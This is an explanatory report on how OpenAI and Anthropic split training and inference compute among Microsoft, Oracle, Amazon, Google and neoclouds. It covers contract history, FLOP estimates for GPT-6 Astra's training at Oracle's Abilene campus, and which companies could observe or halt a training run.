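# How frontier AI developers split their computing among several cloud and datacenter companies

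## What a frontier developer rents, and from whom

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level. Two of the largest, OpenAI and Anthropic, own very little of the computing they use, and each now rents from several companies at once. The supplier people associate with a developer may therefore have had little to do with its latest model. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that Microsoft "remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner" and that its products would ship first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Yet Oracle, a software company that now rents out AI chips on a vast scale, wrote in November that OpenAI had trained its GPT-6 Astra model at Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas. *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) reproduces the post in full. The title "primary cloud" is therefore little help in working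 out who could watch, limit or halt the training of a powerful model.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, names Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. CoreWeave is the largest of the neoclouds, newer cloud providers that mainly rent out AI chips. By contrast, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI divisions presumably work mostly on machines their parent companies own, though Meta also rents from Google and CoreWeave. xAI already owned most of its computing before SpaceX bought the company.

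### Training, inference and distance

Frontier developers rent accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, but Google makes its own, the TPU, and Amazon makes Trainium. A cluster is a large number of accelerators connected by a network fast enough for them to work on one job.

That job may be training or inference. A training run is one continuous process of producing a model, from pre-training on a huge body of data to later reinforcement learning, in which the model is adjusted based on its scores on tasks. In pre-training, each group of chips processes its own slice of the data and calculates how to change the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The groups then pool their results, update the weights and start the next step. A large model also doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so chips must pass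 intermediate results to each other within each step. These exchanges repeat many thousands of times, and one slow link can leave the rest of the cluster idle.

Connections between GPUs get much slower with distance. NVIDIA puts 72 of its Blackwell GPUs in one rack, the GB200 NVL72, and gives each a connection of 1.8 terabytes per second to the others, or 900 gigabytes each way. For traffic leaving the rack, SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, lists one 400-gigabit link per GPU, which carries 50 gigabytes per second, one-eighteenth as much. Engineers therefore keep the heaviest traffic inside the rack and set the racks as close together as power and cooling allow. Oracle (2025) describes clusters of up to 800,000 GPUs on campuses whose buildings sit within a two-kilometer radius, a design it first deployed at Abilene. Light in a glass fiber covers two kilometers in about ten microseconds.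 Oracle also splits the network into separate planes, so that traffic can move around a fault and the job doesn't have to restart from its last saved copy. OpenAI wanted 20 to 40 times the computing of a typical 50-megawatt datacenter in a single location, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. It too can need a group of closely connected chips, since one copy of a very large model may spread over dozens of them. SemiAnalysis attributes the GB200's strength in serving such models to the fast links inside its rack. But separate copies of a model don't need to exchange data, so a developer can run one in Texas and another in Virginia, on machines from different companies, and users will hardly notice. Reinforcement learning falls in between, because much of the work is generating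 attempts, which is a form of inference.

Training and inference compete for the same chips. One estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* put inference at 44% of OpenAI's computing. Some of the rest goes into experiments that lead up to a final training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* suggests that GPT-5 probably took more computing than GPT-4.5 when those experiments are counted, even though its final run took less. An outsider can therefore infer little about the size of any one run from a contract for a gigawatt of capacity.

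### From chips to FLOP

The usual measure of a run's size is total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP per second measures a cluster's speed. A run's total FLOP is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed that goes into useful work, and the length of the run.

For an example of 100,000 GB200-class chips, the rate to use is 2.5×10^15 FLOP per second per GPU in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. Nvidia's specification lists 360 petaFLOP per second for a 72-GPU rack, or 5×10^15 per GPU, but that rate assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips numbers that engineers have set to zero in a fixed pattern. Ordinary training doesn't use sparsity, which doubles the rate. Tirumala and Wong (2024), presenting the Blackwell design for Nvidia, gave 4,096 operations per clock cycle without sparsity and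 8,192 with it for each of the chip's processing blocks. SemiAnalysis also lists 2.5×10^15 FLOP per second.

No chip sustains its peak for long, because it spends part of its time waiting for memory or the network. Assume 40% utilization. Then:

- 100,000 chips × 2.5×10^15 × 0.40 = 10^20 FLOP per second
- 10^20 × 86,400 seconds = 8.6×10^24 FLOP per day
- 10^26 ÷ (8.6×10^24) = about 12 days

The total of 10^26 is also a compute threshold in some laws, above which a developer has legal duties. The 40% utilization is an assumption, but the result is not very sensitive to it. The run takes a little over 15 days at 30% and a little over nine at 50%. The number format matters more. In 8-bit arithmetic the same chips run twice as fast, and at the same utilization they would finish the run in six days.

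The example is realistic. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that Astra was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive as saying they were Grace Blackwell GPUs, the family that includes the GB200. The article's text changes Huang's figure to 100,000 server racks, which would mean 7.2 million GPUs. Nvidia also sells a "GB200 superchip" that holds two GPUs, so a count of superchips must be doubled to get the number of GPUs.

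OpenAI has not disclosed how long Astra's training took. At the rate in the example, a 90-day run would total about 8×10^26 FLOP. Abilene has also grown well beyond 100,000 chips. Epoch AI's datacenter database lists the site at the equivalent of about 1.02 million H100s, an earlier Nvidia chip, or roughly 400,000 GB200-class chips. A single job that could use all of them at 40% utilization would pass 10^26 FLOP in three days.

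### Who holds what at a site

Several companies have different roles in the Abilene campus that OpenAI uses, so "Oracle's campus" is shorthand. The energy company Lancium owns the land and supplies the power together with the developer Crusoe, according to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*. Crusoe built the datacenter, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. In *The Stargate Data Center Layer Cake*, Siegler also lists the bank JPMorgan and the investment firm Blue Owl among the companies involved, and cites a Financial Times report that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on the Nvidia chips inside. Oracle (2025) stated in a fact sheet that the campus runs on Oracle's cloud. OpenAI is the tenant and uses the computing capacity.

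| Layer | Holder at Abilene | What the holder physically controls |
|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Lancium and Crusoe | Grid connection, generators, the meter for the whole site |
| Building | Crusoe and its investors | Cooling, power to each hall, the doors |
| Chips | Oracle | The accelerators as property: who gets them when a lease ends |
| Operation | Oracle | Network switches, storage, the controls that start, stop or isolate each server |
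| Tenant | OpenAI | No hardware; its software, its data and the choice of what to run |

All of these companies could stop a training run, but with very different precision. The company that controls the power can cut it to the whole campus, which also stops every other job there. It can tell from the meter that the site is working hard, but can tell little about what the work is. The building's owner can close a single hall and knows what equipment has been brought in. An operator can disconnect one customer's machines while leaving the next customer's running, and it knows how many chips that customer has and how many days they have been busy. Those are most of the numbers in the conversion above, so an operator could estimate the size of a run without reading the customer's code. Only the customer knows for certain what the run is for, and whether the operator could tell training from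 inference, or reach the weights, depends on how the two companies have divided access to the servers.

One company may hold several of these layers. Oracle has the chips and handles operations at Abilene, and Amazon owns the hardware at the Indiana site where Anthropic is the tenant. How much a company owns varies most among neoclouds. Measured AI's *Neoclouds* ranks six of them on this, from Crusoe, whose ownership starts with power plants, through CoreWeave, which leases much of what it runs, to Fluidstack, which is purely a tenant. Microsoft also rents some capacity from neoclouds and rents it on to its own customers, as Epoch AI notes, so a developer with a Microsoft contract may be using another company's machines.

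### Three meanings of "multi-cloud"

People in the industry use "multi-cloud" to mean buying computing from several suppliers, using several kinds of chip, or selling through several companies' clouds. Anthropic (2026) described all three practices in a single announcement. It was buying several gigawatts of TPU capacity through Google and the chip designer Broadcom while keeping Amazon as its "primary cloud provider and training partner". It also trains and runs its Claude models on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and sells Claude to customers through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

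Suppliers and chip types vary independently. A developer could rent Nvidia GPUs from five companies and keep one set of software, or rent both TPUs and GPUs from Google alone and need two sets. OpenAI has leaned toward the first approach, using Nvidia chips at Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, but it is now also developing its own hardware. Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, reported the first measured results from a project named Jalapeño. The distinction between suppliers and chip types affects oversight because a run on one kind of chip can in principle move to any supplier that has enough of them, whereas a run on TPUs depends on chips that Google designs.

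Where a model is sold does not show where it was trained. On release day, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed the company's own interface and Amazon's cloud as places where the model would be available, and Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, listed Azure as well. Neither list included Oracle, whose campus was used for the training. Sales channels matter when a contract ties them to the supply of computing. Microsoft both supplies OpenAI with computing and sells OpenAI's models, and the April 2026 agreement covers both roles. OpenAI may now sell through any cloud, but its products still go to Azure first unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them.

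### Why developers split their computing

Developers probably use several suppliers mainly because computing is scarce. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* puts the company's computing at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and about 1.9 in 2025, and calls compute "the scarcest resource in AI". Few suppliers can find that much new power and that many chips on their own in two years; at Abilene, Crusoe applied to build a 360-megawatt power plant five months before OpenAI announced the project. A developer in a hurry takes whatever capacity is available, and if that capacity is TPUs or Trainium, it has a reason to learn to use them. Price and bargaining position also matter, though the companies say less about them in public. A customer that can go elsewhere can expect better terms at renewal, and one that can run each task on the cheapest suitable chip gets more work out of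 the same budget. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also cite resilience. That argument is strongest for inference, where a developer can send requests to another site when one fails. A training run that loses its campus needs another free cluster of similar size, which a contract with a second supplier does not guarantee.

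## OpenAI and Microsoft: from sole supplier to primary cloud

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider, according to Neowin's *Microsoft and OpenAI revise historic partnership*. For more than five years, OpenAI could get new computing only from Microsoft or with Microsoft's consent. The two companies rewrote their contract three times between January 2025 and April 2026. Each version gave OpenAI more freedom over where it buys computing or sells its models, and gave Microsoft something in return.

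Several of the terms depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that equals people at a wide range of tasks.

| Version | New capacity | Where OpenAI may sell | Microsoft's license | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Azure only | Microsoft is the preferred partner for new products | Some technology that predates AGI | Microsoft invests $1 billion |
| January 2025 | Microsoft has a right of first refusal | Programming interface (API) on Azure only | Models and infrastructure, to 2030 | Each company pays the other a share of revenue; OpenAI places a new Azure order of undisclosed size |
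| October 2025 | OpenAI may buy anywhere | APIs on Azure only, except for US national security customers; other products on any cloud | Exclusive, models and products to 2032 | OpenAI orders $250 billion more of Azure; revenue share lasts until a panel verifies AGI |
| April 2026 | OpenAI may buy anywhere | Any cloud, but Azure first | Non-exclusive, to 2032 | OpenAI pays a capped share to 2030; Microsoft pays none |

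### How a right of first refusal works

While Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, it could see nearly all the computing OpenAI used, and OpenAI's growth depended on how fast Microsoft could build. In January 2025, on the day OpenAI and its partners announced the Stargate datacenter program, Microsoft gave up exclusivity on new capacity but kept a right of first refusal. In the same announcement, Microsoft approved OpenAI's plans to build additional capacity, mainly for research and training, so training was among the first kinds of work that OpenAI could move off Azure.

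Suppose OpenAI needs one gigawatt by the end of 2027, and Oracle offers to supply it in Texas at a certain price. OpenAI must first take the order to Microsoft, with the size, date and terms, and may sign with Oracle only if Microsoft declines. If Microsoft accepts, the gigawatt goes onto Azure and Oracle's work on the bid is wasted. Contracts of this kind usually forbid the customer to give the rival better terms than the holder of the right turned down, so that the customer can't deliberately make the first offer unattractive. Microsoft and OpenAI have not published whether their contract included such a rule, or how long Microsoft had to answer.

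Such a right was less of a burden for Microsoft than exclusivity, because Microsoft had no duty to build anything and could choose which orders to take. It also gave Microsoft early notice of each large purchase and made bidding riskier for competitors, who would have to line up land, power and chips for a project that Microsoft might then take.

A right of first refusal is of little use, though, to a company with no spare capacity. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI agreed to run some of its services on Google's cloud, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026). Microsoft still held the right at the time, so it presumably declined the work or consented to the move. On an April 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) told investors that demand for Azure still exceeded supply and that the shortage would last at least through the end of the year, despite about $190 billion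 in planned capital spending.

### What Microsoft exchanged for $250 billion

Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on October 28, 2025. OpenAI was converting its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and needed Microsoft's agreement to do so. In a single sentence of their joint announcement, the companies reported that OpenAI had contracted to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services and that Microsoft would no longer have first refusal (OpenAI, 2025). Neither company said that one was given in return for the other, and the agreement settled much else, but such a trade would make commercial sense because Microsoft would be exchanging an option on orders of unknown size for one very large order.

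That order was large for OpenAI, whose revenue was then reportedly running at a little over $13 billion a year. It also added to Microsoft's backlog, the revenue customers had contracted for but Microsoft had not yet earned. The day after the announcement, Microsoft reported a backlog of nearly $400 billion. A quarter later it reported $625 billion, of which Foley attributes 45%, or about $281 billion, to OpenAI.

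OpenAI has begun to spend at a matching rate. Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*, which also cites a Bloomberg estimate that OpenAI accounts for perhaps 70% of Microsoft's AI sales. Citing the quarterly filing, dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) reports that Microsoft took in $10 billion from OpenAI from July to September 2026, about 11% of its revenue. Both sums include OpenAI's revenue-share payments as well as its cloud bills. Even if all of it were Azure spending, $10 billion a quarter would take more than six years to use up the $250 billion order. The order is firm, but it depends on OpenAI's ability to keep paying, and the amount OpenAI owed Microsoft but had not yet paid rose from $6 billion to $7.2 billion in three months.

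In return, Microsoft lost its advance notice of OpenAI's expansion and its power to keep a rival out by taking the order itself. It is debatable how much losing that power hurt Microsoft, which was short of chips and couldn't have supplied many more gigawatts. Once it was no longer expected to serve OpenAI first, it could also give capacity to its own products and to other customers, including Anthropic. The loss of advance notice matters more for oversight, because since October 2025 OpenAI has been able to order a training cluster from another company without first telling Microsoft how big it is or when it will start.

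Nolan (2025) judged in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* that Microsoft appeared to have won substantial concessions, which is a fair assessment of the ownership and license terms. Microsoft held about 27% of the new corporation, valued at roughly $135 billion. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and covered models developed after AGI. It could also use OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until a panel of experts verified AGI, whichever came first.

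The announcement excludes model weights, architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning models from "research IP", and adds that Microsoft "retains these non-Research IP rights". Lockwood, who keeps detailed notes on AI infrastructure, found the wording unclear and asked whether Microsoft has rights to both kinds of property on different terms. The Decoder reads it that way, and the wording supports this. If so, Microsoft's license lets it use a finished model whether OpenAI trained it at Oracle's campus in Abilene or in an Azure datacenter. But a license to the finished model doesn't let Microsoft monitor or stop a training run.

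### Amazon and the limits of exclusivity

Within days of gaining this freedom, OpenAI agreed in November 2025 to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. In February 2026 it enlarged that agreement by $100 billion over eight years, and Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*. Foley notes that OpenAI also planned to use two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips for certain workloads. The two purchases total $138 billion, more than half the Azure commitment.

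Under the October terms, OpenAI could buy all this without asking Microsoft, but the plan for Amazon to sell Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents, was a problem. AWS would be Frontier's exclusive outside cloud distributor, while Microsoft still had exclusive rights to host OpenAI's APIs, which other companies' software uses to send requests to OpenAI's models.

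In a joint statement on the day of the Amazon announcement, OpenAI and Microsoft said that Azure remained the exclusive provider of "stateless" APIs. A stateless request contains everything the model needs to answer it, and the service keeps no record of it afterwards. A stateful service keeps a record of earlier steps, stores files and can continue a task for days, which is how most agents work. Any stateless call that arose from OpenAI's work with Amazon would still run on Azure, and so would Frontier. An Amazon customer might therefore buy an agent platform from Amazon that is hosted on Microsoft's machines.

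In the statement, the companies said their agreements had "always contemplated" partnerships like Amazon's. But Foley reports that Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the deal, though it took no legal action. The distinction was a weak basis for an exclusive right, because a stateful agent works largely by making a long series of model calls, and an engineer can package the same call as a separate request or as one step inside a running session. Lawyers would have had to decide, with tens of billions of dollars at stake, which of these counted as an API.

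OpenAI had its own reasons to want more independence from Microsoft. In a March 2026 document for investors, it warned that its business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership, or if OpenAI failed to diversify its partners. The Standard's *OpenAI warns Microsoft ties pose risk ahead of potential IPO CNBC reports* quotes the passage and a spokesperson's reply that it was a standard legal risk factor. The document also listed OpenAI's reliance on computing resources as a risk, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*. OpenAI did depend on Microsoft, which was its largest shareholder from the technology industry, a main supplier, its licensee and the host of its APIs.

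### The amendment of April 2026

The amendment of April 27, 2026 ended the argument over stateless calls by removing the exclusivity that had caused it. OpenAI may now serve all of its products on any cloud, and Microsoft's license through 2032 is no longer exclusive. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share through 2030 at the same percentage, but with a cap on the total.

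Siegler puts the percentage at 20 and notes that the companies have not disclosed the cap. He describes the payment as a cut of sales hosted on Azure, but the companies said in their February statement that the arrangement had always included revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other clouds. If it still does, Microsoft earns money when Amazon sells an OpenAI model, at least until the payments reach the cap.

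The payments to 2030 are also "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so they no longer depend on whether OpenAI achieves AGI. The software developer Willison traces the history of the AGI clause. An earlier, undisclosed version of the contract reportedly treated AGI as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Under the October 2025 version, OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent panel would verify the declaration. While the clause was in force, a scientific judgment about a model could have ended the payments and some of Microsoft's rights, so both companies had a financial interest in that judgment.

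The companies cited flexibility, certainty and the wish to spread the benefits of AI broadly when they announced the change. On Microsoft's April earnings call two days later, Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said the company still had royalty-free use of a frontier model until 2032, OpenAI as a large customer, and its shares in OpenAI. He added that Microsoft's own customers now expected a choice of models. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, valued the end of Microsoft's payments to OpenAI and the predictability of a revenue share that now had a fixed end date.

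Investors were less pleased at first. Microsoft's shares fell about 3% on the day, while Amazon's and Alphabet's rose slightly. The Next Web attributes this to Azure losing an advantage over its rivals. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes the amendment as a simple trade of exclusivity for an end to Microsoft's payments. To Foley, the amendment seemed to make official what was already happening. She quotes two colleagues at the research firm Directions on Microsoft. Wes Miller thought the change would help with regulators worried about lock-in. David Berry thought Microsoft had the better position, since it can now offer the best models from any developer, while OpenAI must stay among the best to attract cloud providers.

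Foley's account fits the sequence of events best. OpenAI had promised Amazon more than the old contract clearly allowed, and Microsoft chose to accept payment for conceding instead of suing. The amendment did not cancel OpenAI's $250 billion Azure commitment, which Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026 still cited, according to the Polish technology site CentrumXP.

### A private limit on training compute

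The October 2025 agreement also restricted Microsoft, through a clause that grew out of an older, broader restriction. Fortune (2025) reports that until then, Microsoft could not pursue AGI on its own and its contract capped the size of the models it could train. "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation," Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, told the magazine. Without the new agreement, the ban on independent AGI work would have lasted until 2030, according to The Decoder.

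The October terms freed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, and nine days later Suleyman announced a "superintelligence" team. The one remaining restriction was that if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone declared that AGI had been achieved, its models would be "subject to compute thresholds". According to the October announcement, those thresholds were well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models at the time. The restriction did not apply to models Microsoft built without OpenAI's intellectual property.

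The thresholds read most naturally as upper limits, though the companies published neither a number nor a unit. The announcement compares the thresholds with "the size of systems used to train leading models", which could mean the size of the cluster or the total computation of a run. Fortune's description of the older cap has the same ambiguity. It defines the measure as calculations per second, then calls it an approximation of cumulative computing.

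Two hypothetical limits show how much these readings differ. The cluster of 100,000 GB200-class chips in the earlier example sustained 10^20 FLOP per second. A limit of 10^27 total FLOP would require Microsoft to stop such a cluster after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Under a limit of 200,000 chips, Microsoft could run the same cluster for a year and reach about 3×10^27 FLOP.

The limit's purpose was likely commercial, since a licensee with more chips than OpenAI could apply OpenAI's methods at a larger scale and overtake it. Unlike a compute threshold in law, a private limit like this is enforceable only by the other party to the contract, and the two parties can agree to drop it at any time. The companies did not name anyone to check compliance. Microsoft would have run any such training on its own machines, so OpenAI would have depended on Microsoft's figures or on an audit right that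 neither company has made public. An auditor might have found it harder to determine whether a given model used OpenAI's property at all than to measure its compute, since staff who have studied OpenAI's code can carry ideas from it into a new project.

It is not publicly known whether the limit survived April 2026. The April announcement contains nothing about compute thresholds. It describes an amended agreement, and an amendment normally leaves in place whatever it doesn't change, so the limit may still apply. But the limit was to last only until someone declared AGI, and under the April terms the revenue share no longer depends on AGI. The Next Web reports that the companies dropped the AGI clause entirely. If there is no longer a process for declaring AGI, the limit either lost its end date or was removed with the rest of the clause. Nadella told investors that Microsoft had "all the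 IP rights" to OpenAI's frontier model until 2032 and that "we fully plan to exploit it". This suggests that Microsoft faces no serious restriction, but his statement would also be true if the limit were still in place and too high to matter yet.

If the limit survives in its October form, training systems may now be close enough to it for it to have a practical effect. The companies set it relative to the training systems of 2025, and OpenAI has since trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs.

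### OpenAI's models reach Google Cloud

Google, which already supplied OpenAI with computing, also became a seller of OpenAI's models on October 21, 2026. OpenAI announced that its frontier models and its coding agent, Codex, were coming to Model Garden, Google Cloud's catalog of AI models. Customers who have committed to spending a set amount with Google can count purchases of OpenAI's models toward it, according to *OpenAI Brings Frontier Models and Codex to Google Cloud's Model Garden* (2026).

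Google began with an invite-only preview of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Participants could use the models for development and internal testing but not in live products (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud's Model Garden in Limited Preview*, 2026). The companies planned to make the models generally available within weeks. Google also promised business customers that their data would not be used to train models (Pogorelec, *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI*, 2026).

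Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI could not have offered its API this way, except to US national security customers. The arrangement is also odd because Google's own Gemini models compete with OpenAI's. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, said the aim was to let customers choose the right model for each job. OpenAI's announcement refers to "native access" backed by Google's infrastructure, which suggests that the models run on Google's machines. If so, Google's hardware holds a rival's model weights, including those of a model that OpenAI trained on Oracle's campus and that Microsoft is licensed to use.

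### What "primary cloud" requires

The title "primary cloud partner" now has one published consequence, the rule in OpenAI's April announcement that products go to Azure first, with an exception for capabilities that Microsoft does not support. Otherwise, Azure must get each new product no later than other clouds. A long head start doesn't seem necessary, because OpenAI named Amazon's cloud as an outlet for GPT-6 Astra on the day of release.

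The exception has the odd wording "cannot and chooses not to" on both OpenAI's and Microsoft's websites, while The Next Web and Foley paraphrase it with "or". If OpenAI built an agent product that needed a kind of storage Azure lacks, "or" would let it launch elsewhere just because Microsoft couldn't provide the storage. Read literally, "and" means Microsoft must also decide against adding it. On that reading, Microsoft has something like a right of first refusal over products, in place of the one it gave up over computing. The full contract may well settle the point, but the companies have published only a summary.

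Microsoft commits to little in return. It must support what a new product needs or let OpenAI launch it elsewhere. The summary contains no promise to build a given amount of capacity for OpenAI, reserve chips for training or match another supplier's price. Any obligations Microsoft has in exchange for the $250 billion are part of the separate purchase commitment, whose delivery schedule is also private.

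Training is not part of the definition. No published term requires OpenAI to train any model on Azure, to place a minimum share of its training there, or to tell Microsoft when it starts a large run at another company's site. The $250 billion is for "Azure services" in general, so OpenAI could in principle spend all of it on inference and ordinary cloud computing. Nadella described OpenAI as a large customer for other computing as well as for AI accelerators.

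Microsoft, like any operator, can still see, limit or stop what OpenAI runs on Azure. When Azure was OpenAI's exclusive cloud, that included almost everything OpenAI ran. If Microsoft shut down every OpenAI job on its machines today, OpenAI would lose much of its capacity to serve customers, but a training run at Abilene could continue.

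## Oracle's Abilene campus and OpenAI's other large sites

Oracle first supplied OpenAI through Microsoft. In June 2024, while Microsoft was still OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, Oracle (2024) announced that the three companies would extend Microsoft's Azure AI platform onto Oracle's cloud to give OpenAI more capacity. Either Oracle or Microsoft could presumably have cut off an OpenAI job, because Oracle had the machines and Microsoft had the platform that ran on them. Oracle was advertising clusters of up to 64,000 Blackwell GPUs or GB200 superchips. At two GPUs per superchip, the largest superchip cluster would have had about 128,000 GPUs, enough on paper for the run that produced GPT-6 Astra two years later.

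OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes Stargate, a new company that would invest $500 billion over four years in computing for OpenAI, beginning with $100 billion immediately. The first shareholders were OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and MGX, an Emirati fund. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. Oracle, Nvidia and OpenAI would build and operate the computing system together, and construction had already begun in Texas.

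OpenAI soon began to use the name Stargate more loosely. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025), published that July, calls Stargate the company's "overarching AI infrastructure platform", a label that covers its dealings with Oracle, SoftBank and CoreWeave. Someone who wanted the records of a training run at "a Stargate site" would therefore need to know which companies hold the contracts there.

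### The $300 billion contract

The July 2025 agreement was for 4.5 gigawatts of US capacity, in addition to the Abilene campus. Microsoft still had its right of first refusal, so it presumably declined to supply this capacity itself. OpenAI put the total, including Abilene, at over five gigawatts and over two million chips, which works out to about 2.5 kilowatts of site power per chip.

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in September that OpenAI had confirmed an agreement to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years. The Decoder's *OpenAI signs $300 billion cloud contract with Oracle, according to WSJ* adds that the contract starts in 2027 and accounts for most of the $317 billion in new contracts that Oracle had just reported. Oracle's shares rose more than 42% on news of that backlog.

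These figures give a rough price per chip:

- $300 billion ÷ 5 years = $60 billion a year
- 4.5 gigawatts ÷ 2.5 kilowatts = 1.8 million chips
- $60 billion ÷ 1.8 million chips = about $33,000 per chip per year, or $3.80 an hour

The chip count is the least reliable of these numbers, because chips in later generations each draw more power and do more work. Deliveries may also build up gradually, so that OpenAI pays less early on and more later. The estimate still gives a sense of proportion. At $3.80 per chip-hour, a 90-day run on 100,000 chips would cost about $820 million, or 1.4% of an average year's bill. A frontier training run would therefore be hard to spot in Oracle's accounts with OpenAI, though Oracle's engineers would have a much better chance of noticing it.

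### Who decides what runs at Abilene

Abilene was already in use when OpenAI signed for the other 4.5 gigawatts. Oracle delivered the first racks of GB200 chips in June 2025, and within weeks OpenAI was running early training and inference on them. Lancium owns the land, Crusoe built the datacenter, and Oracle bought the chips and runs the cloud service.

Financiers such as JPMorgan and Blue Owl have no part in the daily running of a site. They usually have a claim on the building, the equipment or the rent, and if the borrower stops paying, they may be able to force a sale or choose a new tenant. This claim does not give them information about what a customer is computing, so they would probably learn of a training run from the news.

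*OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute* describes a division of roles in Stargate in which OpenAI receives processing power and Oracle provides the hardware and software infrastructure. That division fits Abilene, where OpenAI chooses the work and Oracle's staff maintain the systems that assign servers to a customer and can withdraw them. The "operational responsibility" that OpenAI took on in January 2025 seems to have meant directing the building program, since OpenAI itself describes Abilene as running on Oracle's cloud.

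Oracle and OpenAI have not published the terms on which Oracle may stop OpenAI's work at Abilene. Cloud contracts commonly let a provider suspend a customer that doesn't pay, breaks the law or endangers the provider's network. Those grounds probably wouldn't cover a lawful, paid-for training run that someone at Oracle thought too dangerous. Oracle is technically able to stop the work, but it may have no right to do so for that reason. It also has a strong financial reason not to, because its plans depend on OpenAI's payments.

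### Where OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra

Oracle has been the most specific about where the training took place. In a statement on November 20, 2026, it called Abilene the campus "where Astra-6 was trained", evidently meaning GPT-6 Astra. Oracle was trying to reassure investors at the time and had an interest in associating itself with a famous model, but OpenAI had already said much the same. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI told reporters in September that it had built Astra with its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs "at its Stargate site in Texas". Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports the same figure and place.

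OpenAI did not name Abilene in that description, and Stargate has other projects in Texas, but the hardware suggests Abilene. In a post quoted in full by Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, Huang wrote that OpenAI trained Astra on "~100K+ NVIDIA Grace Blackwell NVLink72". NVLink72 is Nvidia's name for its 72-GPU racks, and a hundred thousand GPUs would fill about 1,400 of them. Abilene has these racks. In November, Shackelford, Oracle's next big campus in Texas, had not yet received its newer-generation racks.

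An earlier remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is weaker evidence. On March 12, 2026, he told a conference that the company was training what he hoped would be the best model in the world "on the first site in Abilene". The timeline *GPT 6* takes this model to be GPT-6, but it could equally have been GPT-5.5. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) described GPT-5.5 as the company's latest and smartest model and said it was trained at Abilene on GB200 systems. Either way, OpenAI has trained at least two of its leading models at Abilene.

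OpenAI has not confirmed that every stage of Astra's training took place there. The pre-training run probably did, because pre-training needs a single fast network more than the other stages do. Other parts, such as early experiments and generating attempts for reinforcement learning, could have run elsewhere. Axios also reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model whose training other models helped to supervise in a significant way. Those models were doing inference, which might have run on Azure or any other cloud OpenAI uses.

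For the main run, however, one operator very likely controlled the whole cluster at a single campus. If a court or government had ordered Oracle to disconnect those machines in the summer of 2026, the run would have stopped, at least until OpenAI found another free cluster of that size and moved the last saved copy of the model there. It is not publicly known whether Oracle estimated the run's total computation.

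Huang ended his post with "400K GPUs coming online next". He didn't name a site, but the number roughly matches Epoch AI's estimate of Abilene's total capacity. If he meant Abilene, the same operator could host a run there four times as large as Astra's.

### One tenant's credit

Oracle has to spend most of the money before it can charge OpenAI for computing, because it must first order chips, commit to renting the buildings and install the network. Investors cover the gap, and Oracle's main assurance to them is its very large contract with OpenAI. The agreed payments would let Oracle repay its lenders and keep a profit, but if OpenAI cannot pay, Oracle still owes its bondholders and landlords and has to find another customer for chips that lose value every year.

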